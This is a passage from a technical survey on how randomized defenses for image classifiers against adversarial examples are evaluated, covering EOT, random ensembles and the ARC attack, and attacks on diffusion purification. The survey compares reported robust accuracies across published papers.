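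The resizing paper's own attack did much worse because it chose a small set of patterns once and optimized against that set throughout. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 adjustable color values, so there are many ways to fool the classifier under a few given patterns, and most of them depend on exactly how the perturbation lines up with those patterns. The attack overfits, as a large network does when it trains on a handful of examples. Its success on its own patterns is like a training score, and its success on the defender's next pattern is like a test score. EOT samples new patterns at every step, so the optimization does not keep favoring a perturbation that works for only a few of them.

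Guo, Rana and colleagues, in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018), proposed five transformations, with accuracy above 60% for the strongest. They called the attacker's lack of access to the random draw "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping and rescaling, and substitute gradients against JPEG compression and reduced color depth. They combined the two techniques against the other two transformations, which are both random and non-differentiable. One of these drops random pixels and fills them in again, and the other rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The attacks reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered.

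### Why plain PGD often suffices

These results made EOT the standard tool and suggested that earlier attacks had failed because they didn't use it. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by repeating the published attacks with one fresh random draw per step, changing only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

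| Defense | EOT: steps × draws | Success | One draw per step: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The resizing defense was thought to require 30,000 gradient computations to break, but 200 were enough. Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over the draws. If the steps are small, x' hardly moves during 30 of them, so 30 single-draw steps roughly equal one step along an averaged gradient. For random cropping, they had to cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 to get this effect.

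Missing averaging isn't why the original evaluations failed. Xie and colleagues kept their patterns fixed, whereas plain PGD with a new pattern at each step uses 200 patterns in 200 steps. Dhillon and colleagues took only one step, which left nothing to average over.

But small steps do not always replace EOT. In the pixel example above, PGD with one draw per step would brighten the pixel on three steps out of four, and so drift the wrong way however small the steps were. It uses only the sign of each gradient, so the rare large gradients count no more than the common small ones. Averaging before taking the sign avoids this. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, EOT began to help when the randomness was strong. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack using 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 single-draw steps and 40.3%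 of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each. With half as much noise, plain PGD did well if it ran for longer.

They advise starting with the standard attack and tuning it before trying anything more elaborate. If plain PGD already breaks a defense, reporting only the elaborate attack falsely implies that the defense would stop a simpler attacker.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The obvious response for defenders was to add more randomness. Raff and colleagues did so on a large scale with the Barrage of Random Transforms, which remained unbroken for three years. They had tested it with substitute gradients from small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation.

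Sitawarin and colleagues, in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the defense because the original code was not public, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at radius 16/255. The rebuilt defense labeled 88.10% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 52.32% when the attack used the learned substitutes, and to 36.49% when it used the crudest substitute, which treats every transformation as if it does nothing. Accuracy fell to 25.24% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they exist and the learned substitutes only for the rest.

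The learned substitutes couldn't imitate cropping and enlarging. Each output pixel of the substitute network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping and enlarging a 224 by 224 pixel image moves content much further. Because the defense applies several transformations in a row, one bad substitute can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this type they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning the parameters automatically for robustness. The study's best-known figures come from this tuned defense, not from the Barrage itself. According to the abstract, the new attack cut accuracy by 83% and the usual EOT attack cut it by 19%, but these figures are percentage points. Accuracy was 89.04% without an attack, 6.34% under the new attack and 70.79% under standard EOT, which are drops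 of 82.7 and 18.25 points. In relative terms, the new attack removed 93% of the accuracy and standard EOT about 20%.

Three changes to standard EOT made the new attack stronger. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the network's raw class scores over the draws, then subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score for a wrong class, which gives a less noisy gradient. It also gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's shortcut connections, because these transfer better from one draw to another. The third change is momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and so averages across steps. Momentum alone left accuracy at 23%, and the other two changes without momentum left it at 51%.

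An evaluation can therefore use EOT correctly and still be wrong by 64 points. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.83% under standard EOT and 29.91% under the new attack. Nobody could have known in advance whether the gap would be large or small. For other reasons, standard EOT also has trouble with some random ensembles and with diffusion purification.

Ready-made attack suites did even worse. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench figures, has a version for randomized classifiers that averages 20 draws per step. The tuned defense kept 88.62% accuracy against it, almost the same as with no attack. One reason is that AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop at the first wrong label. That is enough against a deterministic network, which repeats the error every time, but a randomized one may classify the same input correctly on the next draw.

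### Robustness at the price of accuracy

Even when strong randomness hinders the attacker, it also causes errors on ordinary images unless the classifier is invariant to the transformation. A classifier is invariant if its label for the transformed image always matches its label for the original. Defenders usually train on transformed images to get this invariance. But if the classifier is perfectly invariant, an x' that fools the undefended network also fools it under every draw, so the defense does nothing.

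The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works this out for inputs that are single numbers. Inputs labeled +1 are normally distributed with mean +1, and inputs labeled −1 are normally distributed with mean −1, both with standard deviation 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of the input, and the attacker may shift each input by up to 1. The defender adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to each input. The defender can then move the decision boundary to account for the added mean, and finally take a majority vote over many draws.

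| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Boundary moved as well | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote as well | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The third column is the measure that Gao and colleagues use. On that measure, the defense helps at first, loses part of its benefit when the boundary moves, and loses the rest under the vote. The last column, derived from the same formulas, is ordinary robust accuracy, which counts all inputs, and it stays the same throughout. At this attack strength, the apparent gain comes entirely from fewer inputs being classified correctly before the attack.

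Real networks behaved similarly. Fine-tuning a network on Imagenette images altered by up to six of the Barrage's transformations brought its ordinary accuracy back above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The Gaussian noise defense also became significantly weaker, though not useless. Gao and colleagues conclude that future defenses would have to separate robustness from this loss of invariance, for example by making the randomness matter only on attacked inputs.

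### Switching the randomness off and on again

An attack on a randomized classifier may fail because the defense works or because the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend a test to tell which. The evaluator fixes one random draw, which makes the classifier deterministic, and attacks it. If the attack still fails, the randomness can't be the reason, and the attack is probably faulty. For example, it may not get around a layer that blocks the gradient. Once the attack works, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate starts to fall.

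Success in the first stage shows only that the known-draw error is large. The fall in the success rate as the randomness is restored is more informative. One way to restore the randomness is to let the draw take two values, then four, then eight. While the values are few, the attacker can compute the gradient for each and average exactly, so a fall in the success rate can't come from sampling noise. Once there are too many values for this, the attacker has to sample, and a further fall could mean either that fewer draws share a weakness or that k is too small.

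To address that ambiguity, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack doesn't improve. For a randomized classifier, it makes sense to double k as well. If accuracy drops when k doubles, the attack had not converged, and the earlier accuracy figure was too high.

### DRIFT and an attack that had not converged

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) presents a defense designed specifically against averaging. It places four small trainable filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each image. Training pushes the filters' loss gradients toward being perpendicular to each other, so that an attacker who averages them should get an incoherent signal. The paper reports 56.74% accuracy on ImageNet for one of its networks, a vision transformer, against PGD with EOT at radius 4/255, using 40 steps and five draws per step.

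Their appendix varies the number of draws for the same network.

| Radius | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, doubling k from 10 to 20 still lowered the defense's robust accuracy by almost 6 points. The attack had not converged even at 20 draws, so the headline figure is at least 18 points too high and 38.57% is only an upper bound. Guesmi and Shafique note that the drop from 10 to 20 draws is "non-negligible" at larger radii, but their main results still use five draws.

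With four filters, an attacker can compute the gradient through each one and average the four exactly instead of sampling. This takes less computation than five random draws, which miss at least one filter 77% of the time if all four are equally likely. An evaluation of this defense should therefore use the exact average.

Perpendicular gradients, the idea behind the defense, also give less protection than they seem to, because they do not oppose each other. If four gradients have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, a small step along their average increases the loss for every filter, half as fast as an equal step along that filter's own gradient. In the transfer tests by Guesmi and Shafique, images optimized against one filter left the transformer at least 70% accurate with any other filter. That is good evidence that the defense works against an attacker who considers only one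 filter, but EOT attacks all four together.

The defense also passed their checks for masked gradients. The gradients were neither tiny nor huge, and they agreed with direct measurements of how the loss changes. Such checks can confirm that each gradient is correct, but not that the attack averaged enough of them.

### How defenses from 2026 report their tests

The DIGN defense of Ye and colleagues, from November 2026, also relies on diverging gradients, but it uses Gaussian noise instead of four filters. The "half as fast" above is 1/√4, and with n perpendicular gradients it becomes 1/√n. Because noise has practically unlimited values, the gain from a shared step can shrink toward zero. Ye and colleagues freeze a robust network and train small added units to cope with noisy images. They then add a smoothing filter, which they apply 50 times in a row.

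Their claim is unusually well specified. The attacker knows all the weights and the noise distribution, and chooses one perturbation before the noise is drawn. The system then makes a single prediction. They write the target as the largest error probability that one shared perturbation can cause, which is the hidden-draw error. For most attacks, they test each finished attack image on 16 fresh noise draws and report the average.

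On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 82.31% accuracy without an attack and 76.11% under the randomized version of AutoAttack, compared with 46.99% for the original network under a deterministic version. Without the filter, accuracy under attack is 69.99%. With the noise switched off, it falls to 37.38%, below that of the original network. The attack therefore works when nothing is random, as the test of Carlini and colleagues requires, and the whole improvement depends on the noise.

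If this result holds up, it is close to what Gao and colleagues asked for, since the noise barely reduces ordinary accuracy. But the same type of AutoAttack left the tuned defense with 88.62% accuracy, which a better attack reduced to 6.34%. Ye and colleagues report that the unfiltered model loses accuracy as the attacker uses more draws, while the filtered one holds up better over the range they tried. The filter may be removing perturbations, or it may be making the gradient harder to use. Fifty passes in a row is a long calculation, and Athalye and colleagues warn that gradients can vanish or explode in such calculations.

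*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer warning sign. Its network uses units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.63% under the randomized AutoAttack with k = 20, but 70.59% under a transfer attack, which builds the adversarial images on a separate, ordinary network without using the defended one. An attacker with full access can also run the transfer attack, so accuracy under a white-box attack should be no higher than accuracy under transfer. If it is higher, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial images that fool the network.

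Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy further, but they still present 76.63% as their main result. They find some reassurance in the fact that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did worse than AutoAttack, as expected when gradients are informative. But a 2019 review by Carlini and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks did badly against randomized models in general, so this comparison is weak evidence. Habibi and colleagues' main PGD test varies the number of steps from 10 to 100 but keeps k at 5, so it doesn't show the effect of changing k, which is what mattered for DRIFT.

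Other recent papers make more limited claims. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defends only against black-box attackers, who need extra queries to average over the randomness. With k = 10, an attack of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 queries, which an operator could notice or limit. Even so, averaging worked against earlier defenses of this kind, with success rates of almost 80% against one and 70% against two others. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests its random image augmentations with up to eight draws per step. At eight draws, only a small advantage over the undefended system remained, so the paper limits its robustness claim to transfer attacks and describes a fully adaptive attacker as an open problem.

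## Random ensembles: the case for mixing classifiers and the attacks on it

A random ensemble is a set of complete classifiers, called members, from which the defender picks one at random for each query. When there are only a few members, an attacker can compute the exact average of their gradients instead of estimating it from random draws. Random ensembles also have an unusually well-developed theory. Even so, the evaluation of one prominent defense of this type reported a large gain in robustness when the defense had actually reduced it. The evaluation was wrong because it attacked the exact average of the members' losses.

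### The game between defender and attacker

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies binary classification as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a perturbation for every input, and the attacker's payoff is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels. A pure Nash equilibrium of this game is a classifier and an attack such that neither player gains by switching.

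Without a penalty for moving inputs, a pure equilibrium can exist trivially, because the attacker may push every input toward the decision boundary, including inputs that can't reach it, and the defender then has no reason to move the boundary. Pinot and colleagues therefore penalize the attacker by λ times the share of inputs moved, with λ between 0 and 1. (A second version penalizes the average distance moved.) The attacker then moves only the inputs that can cross the boundary. This removes the class that was most common in a strip on each side of the boundary, so the defender does better by swapping the labels in the strips. That gives the attacker a new boundary to attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no pure equilibrium.

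They then mix a classifier h₁ with h₂, the defender's best reply to the optimal attack on h₁. In their toy example, the attacker succeeds on 8 points against h₁ and on 7 after adversarial training. When a fair coin toss chooses between h₁ and h₂, six of the eight old attacks and three new ones each work half the time, so the expected number of successes is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

Their theorem holds for any h₁. If the defender picks h₁ with probability α between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1, the attacker's best payoff is strictly lower against the mixture than against h₁ alone.

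The range for α makes the result depend on the attacker's penalty, λ. An attack that fools only h₂ raises the error probability by at most 1 − α and incurs the penalty λ. Since α is above 1 − λ, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the attacker doesn't make it. At λ = 0.1, h₂ must be chosen with probability below 10%. As λ approaches 0, the range for α disappears, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual definition of robust accuracy, in which the attacker incurs no penalty.

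Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and let both sides randomize. In their example on a line, half the data sits at 0, and the attacker can move it left to fool f₁ or right to fool f₂. If the attacker always moves it right, the defender can switch to f₁ and cut the error from 3/4 to 1/2. If the attacker tosses a fair coin for each point, the defender gains nothing by switching. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities. Meunier and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses under mild conditions, the attacker has an optimal strategy and the defender has strategies arbitrarily close to optimal.

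A single classifier is a mixture with all the probability on one member, so the best mixture can't be worse than the best single classifier. The equilibrium theorem doesn't show that the best mixture is better, and Meunier and colleagues left open exactly when randomization is necessary.

### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues based a training method, called boosted adversarial training, on their theorem. The defender trains h₁ by ordinary adversarial training, then trains h₂ normally on adversarial examples generated against h₁. In the main experiments, the defender picks h₁ with probability 0.8 and h₂ with probability 0.2.

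On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 55% accuracy for the mixture under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by two or three points. The evaluation looked careful because the attacker knew both networks and their probabilities, took five times as many steps as in training, and used the exact average loss over the two networks.

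But an attacker could have done better by ignoring h₂. If h₁ is as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, an attack on h₁ alone fools it on 58% of images. The defender picks h₁ 80% of the time, so the average error is at least 0.8 × 58% = 46.4%, even if h₂ never makes a mistake. The mixture's accuracy would then be at most 53.6%, which is lower than the reported 55%.

Meunier and colleagues reported a much smaller gain, a little over one point, from mixtures of up to four networks. Training a mixture of two networks took four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training a mixture of four took twelve times as long. They also attacked the averaged loss, so the gain they reported may be too high for the same reason.

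### How an exact average can miss every member

An example shows how the averaged attack goes wrong. It adds numbers to a picture of two linear classifiers in Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The input is a point (u₁, u₂) in the plane that starts at (0, 0), and the attacker may move it a straight-line distance of at most 1. Classifier f₁ classifies the input correctly as long as u₁ is below 0.8, and f₂ does so as long as u₂ is below 0.8. The defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin.

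Each classifier's score is its remaining margin, 0.8 − u₁ or 0.8 − u₂, and its loss is the standard log(1 + e^(−score)).

| Submitted point | f₁ | f₂ | Average loss | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | right | right | 0.371 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | wrong | right | 0.585 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | right | wrong | 0.585 | 1/2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | right | right | 0.648 | 0 |

The hidden-draw error is 1/2, since no allowed point fools both classifiers. But the average loss is highest at (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither, so running PGD on the average loss leads to that point and gives a robust accuracy of 100%.

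The gradient for f₁ points right and the gradient for f₂ points up, so their average points along the diagonal. A linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to the diagonal would have a gradient in the same direction. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this an auxiliary classifier and prove that, when the members are linear binary classifiers, every step of averaged PGD is identical to a step of ordinary PGD against some auxiliary classifier. The defender never uses that classifier, so a perturbation that fools it may fool neither f₁ nor f₂.

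They call an attack consistent if it finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever an allowed one exists and all members label the original correctly. Their inconsistency theorem states that averaged PGD does not meet this modest requirement.

The proof uses two classifiers that err in opposite directions. In one dimension, suppose f₁ is wrong below −1 and f₂ is wrong above 1, with the original input at 0 and a perturbation radius of 2. At 0 the two gradients cancel, so the attack never moves, although f₂ misclassifies the point 2. This counterexample is fragile, because an attack that starts slightly to one side of 0 moves outward and succeeds. The example in the table is stronger evidence against the method, because with small steps averaged PGD ends at (0.71, 0.71) from any starting point.

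*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be "arbitrarily ineffective". But the standard advice for randomized defenses was to average, and an exact average seemed the best way to follow it. EOT has the same weakness because it also maximizes average loss, and drawing more samples doesn't help. The weakness matters most for defenses that train their members to have perpendicular gradients, such as DRIFT. Even an attack on the exact average over DRIFT's four filters could miss an x' that fools one or two of them.

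### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), which goes after the members one at a time and counts errors instead of averaging losses. For linear members with two labels, it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation, and take the members in order of probability, the most likely first.
2. For the next member, calculate the distance to its decision boundary and the shortest direction across it.
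3. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation that, after rescaling to the allowed radius, the result fools this member if anything within the radius can.
4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy. Go back to step 2 until no members are left.

In the example above, ARC first moves to (1, 0), which fools f₁. For f₂, it then moves about 4 units upward and rescales to (0.24, 0.97). This point fools f₂ but no longer fools f₁, so the expected accuracy is still 1/2 and ARC keeps the point. The resulting error of 1/2 is the true hidden-draw error.

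For neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation around the current image, finds the nearest boundary with another class, takes a small step and repeats. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent when the members are binary linear classifiers, but their evidence for neural networks is only experimental.

They trained their own ensembles with boosted adversarial training and attacked them in both ways. The figures below are for ℓ∞ perturbations, with radius 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

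| Dataset | One adversarially trained network | Ensemble, averaged PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The apparent gain of 15 points on CIFAR-10 became a loss of 5. The single network in the table is also the ensemble's first member, so adding the second member made the system less robust. The same happened with all five network designs Dbouk and Shanbhag tried on CIFAR-10, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. When they varied the probability of using each network, the ensemble was most robust under ARC if it always used the first. They report that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently broke the defense in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*.

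Ten random restarts didn't make averaged PGD stronger. The CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 62.95% accuracy, slightly more than without restarts. The restarts keep the attempt with the highest average loss, which may not fool any of the classifiers, as the table of four points shows. An evaluator who used restarts to check convergence would have been reassured without good reason.

ARC also weakened a common argument for diverse ensembles, that low transfer of attacks between members suggests an attacker can't fool them together. The DVERGE method had produced three networks that were each about 87% accurate on images optimized against another of the three. A random choice among them was 43.36% accurate under averaged PGD but 14.88% accurate under ARC, which means ARC's perturbations fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. As with DRIFT, members can share a weakness even when transfer between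 them is low.

ARC can miss the worst x' too, since consistency requires it to fool only one member. If the limits in the example are 0.6 instead of 0.8, the point (0.71, 0.71) fools both classifiers, and averaged PGD finds it. The one-pass version of ARC goes from (1, 0) to about (0.54, 0.84), fools only f₂ and stops at an error probability of 1/2. The many-step version for networks has more chances to find a point that fools more than one member, but it isn't guaranteed to find one. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, by Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues (2023), names two properties that such attacks should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that no existing attack had both. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image.

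### When a mixture beats its members

Breaking one defense doesn't show that random ensembles can't work. Dbouk and Shanbhag took up the general question in 2023 and answered it completely for two members. Let η₁ and η₂ be the members' own error rates under attack. Let R be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same x'. Mixing gives a lower hidden-draw error than the better member exactly when

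R > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best probabilities are then 1/2 each, and the mixture's error rate is ½(η₁ + η₂ − R). Otherwise the defender should always use the better member. If both members have an error rate of 50% and R is 10%, the mixture's error rate is 45%. If their error rates are 50% and 70%, mixing helps only if R is above 20%.

Boosted adversarial training does badly on this test. Its second network isn't robust, so η₂ is about 100%. The best probabilities in the replication appeared to be about 0.9 and 0.1, which the theorem rules out as a unique optimum. With η₁ = 54% and η₂ = 100%, R can be at most 54%, so the error is at least 50% for any choice of probabilities. These two error rates would have been enough to show that the 61.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was impossible.

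For M members with error rates η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the hidden-draw error is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M. It is at most η_M, so a random ensemble can't be worse than its worst member. An ensemble that averages its members' scores lacks this guarantee. By the lower bound, adding a second member can't reduce the error below that of the first if the second's error rate is more than twice as high.

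Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It trains each new member on attacks against the whole current ensemble, including itself, so that no member loses all its robustness. It also adjusts the probabilities of picking each member during training. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with the simpler method of training several networks separately from different random starting weights and picking one at random. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC at 8/255.

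| Network | Members | One network | Random choice, separate training | Random choice, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

BARRE gains 3 to 5 points over one network, and most of that gain comes from mixing networks that were not trained to differ from one another. Under the bound, five members with an error rate of 58% each could in principle reach 11.6%, far below the ResNet-20 ensemble's 52.65%. The stronger argument for BARRE is that it saves computation. With four members, it came within about 0.1 points of an ensemble that runs all four networks and averages their scores, while running only one network per query.

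Attacks on mixtures are less mature than attacks on single networks, so a better attack could reduce the gain.

### When a deterministic classifier does as well

A mixture can be more robust than every one of its members and still be less robust than some other deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) that, with two labels, there is always a deterministic classifier at least as robust as the mixture.

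A cutoff on the mixture's output probability can give a deterministic classifier that does at least as well as the mixture with a hidden draw. Let p(x') be the probability that the mixture assigns label 1 to x'. For any cutoff c between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that returns label 1 when p(x') is above c. A defender who draws c uniformly at random gets label 1 with probability p(x'), exactly as with the mixture. For an input whose correct label is 0, the attacker does best by choosing the x' with the highest p(x'), whatever c is. Knowing c therefore gives the attacker no advantage, and the average error of the cutoff classifiers equals the mixture's hidden-draw error. At least one cutoff must do as well as the average.

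In Meunier and colleagues' example on the line, which was meant to motivate randomization, a deterministic classifier that applies a cutoff to the mixture's probability of +1 can do much better than the mixture itself. The fair coin toss between f₁ and f₂ gives label +1 with probability 1/2 near the two ends and 0 in the middle. With a cutoff below 1/2, the deterministic classifier returns +1 near both ends, and its error under attack is 100%. With a cutoff of 1/2 or more, it always returns −1 and is wrong on half of the data, with or without an attack. The mixture's error under attack is 75%, the average of the two.

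This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker is penalized for each input it moves, a penalty that is absent here. The result has two other conditions.

One assumption is that the defender can deploy the cutoff classifier. For a random ensemble, this means running every member on each query and weighting their votes, which gives up the savings in computation. The right cutoff may also differ from 1/2, so an ordinary majority vote may not do as well as the mixture.

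Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a condition under which mixing two-label classifiers doesn't help. For any two classifiers in the family, the union and the intersection of the regions where they return label 1 must also be the label-1 regions of classifiers in the family. No random ensemble drawn from such a family improves on the best that single members can achieve. Straight-line classifiers don't meet this condition, because two half-planes usually intersect in a wedge. In one of their examples, no straight line gets the error below 1/3, but choosing between two lines with equal probability reaches 1/4.

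The other condition is that there are only two labels. Take three equally likely points with three different labels, placed so that the perturbation sets of any two overlap but no x' lies in all three. A deterministic classifier, however complex, must give each input in an overlap a single label, so it can protect at most one of the three points, and its error is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can return each of the two competing labels half the time in every overlap, which gives a hidden-draw error of 1/2 at each point and overall.

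*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives several data distributions where randomization significantly lowers the best achievable error. It also identifies three structural conditions the data must meet for randomization to help. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-label theorem doesn't rule out a benefit there. But the examples are artificial, so they don't show that natural images have enough overlaps of this kind to matter.

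### What a claim about a random ensemble can rest on

Random ensembles make robustness claims easier to support because the evaluator can compute the exact error probability at an attacked image x', without sampling or a confidence interval. The evaluator runs every member on x' and adds up the probabilities of the members that get it wrong. When measuring the hidden-draw error on a given set of test images, the only uncertainty is whether the search found the worst x' for each image.

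When an ensemble has few members, the evaluator can also organize that search by looking for an x' against each possible group of members in turn. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the hidden-draw error on an input is the largest total probability of any group that a single x' can fool. Two members form three possible groups (each alone, and both together), and five members form 31. Groups of one are the easiest to test, since they need only ordinary PGD. If an attack on one member produces a higher hidden-draw error than the attack on the full ensemble, the full-ensemble attack has failed. This approach doesn't extend to large ensembles, because finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, as Meunier and colleagues note.

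Any x' the search finds gives a lower bound on the error. An upper bound needs a proof, which can use certificates for the individual members. If each member has a certificate for a known share of inputs, the ensemble's hidden-draw error is at most the average of the uncertified shares, weighted by the members' probabilities. Without certificates, the evaluator can claim only that the listed attacks found no higher error.

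## Diffusion purification: one defense with several robust accuracies

A random ensemble of five networks has only five possible draws, but a diffusion purifier uses hundreds of thousands of random numbers for each small image, so an attacker can neither average over its draws exactly nor go through them one at a time. For the best-known purifier, DiffPure, cited robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 range from about 71% to about 17%. Part of this gap comes from better attacks, and the rest comes from measuring a different error, in one case on a different purifier.

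### Where the draws enter

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). The system first mixes the incoming image x' with Gaussian noise ε:

x_T = √a · x' + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a is about 0.9 in the CIFAR-10 setting. A diffusion model then removes the noise, usually in 100 small steps. At step t, its network estimates the noise still in the image, and the system subtracts a little of that estimate, rescales, and adds a smaller amount of new noise:

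x_{t−1} = (x_t − c_t · estimate(x_t, t)) / s_t + σ_t · z_t.

Here c_t, s_t and σ_t are fixed constants, and z_t is a fresh Gaussian draw. An ordinary classifier labels the final image, so the draw r consists of ε and all the z_t. The standard version, DDPM, adds noise at every step. One variant, DDIM, leaves out the z_t, so ε is its only source of randomness.

The noise is much larger than the attack. Measurements in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) imply that the noise shifts a typical color value by about 40 of the 255 levels, while the attacker may shift each value by at most 8. Nie and colleagues argued that the noise washes out the attacker's alteration and the diffusion model then recovers the clean image.

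In Liu and Wei's tests, purification moved attacked images farther from the originals, from an ℓ2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64. Most of that movement depends on the random draw. When Liu and Wei purified one image many times with fresh draws, the results scattered at a typical distance of 3.3 from their center. For any one draw, though, purification reduces the differences between inputs. When they held the draw fixed and varied the input by about as much as an attacker could, a cloud of images with radius 1.0 shrank to radius 0.24.

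### From 71% to 46% with hidden draws

PGD needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step. Computing it the usual way means keeping the internal values of about 100 passes through a large network in memory, which is more than a graphics processor can hold. Researchers have used four workarounds:

- The substitute gradient (BPDA) treats the purifier as if it did nothing.
- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backward. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
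- A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker differentiates this shorter process directly.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs it. This is slow but, if the code is correct, exact.

Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack with the adjoint method. Later papers quote their robust accuracy as 70.64% for one classifier and 71.29% for a larger one.

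Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested how much DiffPure's measured robustness depended on the gradient used in the attack. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy with the substitute gradient, 74.38% with the adjoint gradient, and 46.84% with the surrogate gradient. The defense and the type of attack were the same, so about 28 points of the apparent robustness under the adjoint gradient came from a poor gradient.

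Lee and Kim also found that robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with EOT. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that stopping at the first wrong label had weakened AutoAttack here too. They changed the code to run each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to their PGD result.

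Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used checkpointing and reached a robust accuracy of 45.83%. This is one point below the figure Lee and Kim reported, but Li and colleagues list 51.13% for Lee and Kim's attack, probably because their main CIFAR-10 experiments use a larger classifier. If so, using the exact gradient lowered robust accuracy by about five points.

| Source | Attack | Gradient | DiffPure's accuracy |
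|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | adjoint | 70.64%, 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | surrogate | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps × 10 draws | exact | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | exact | 48.93% |
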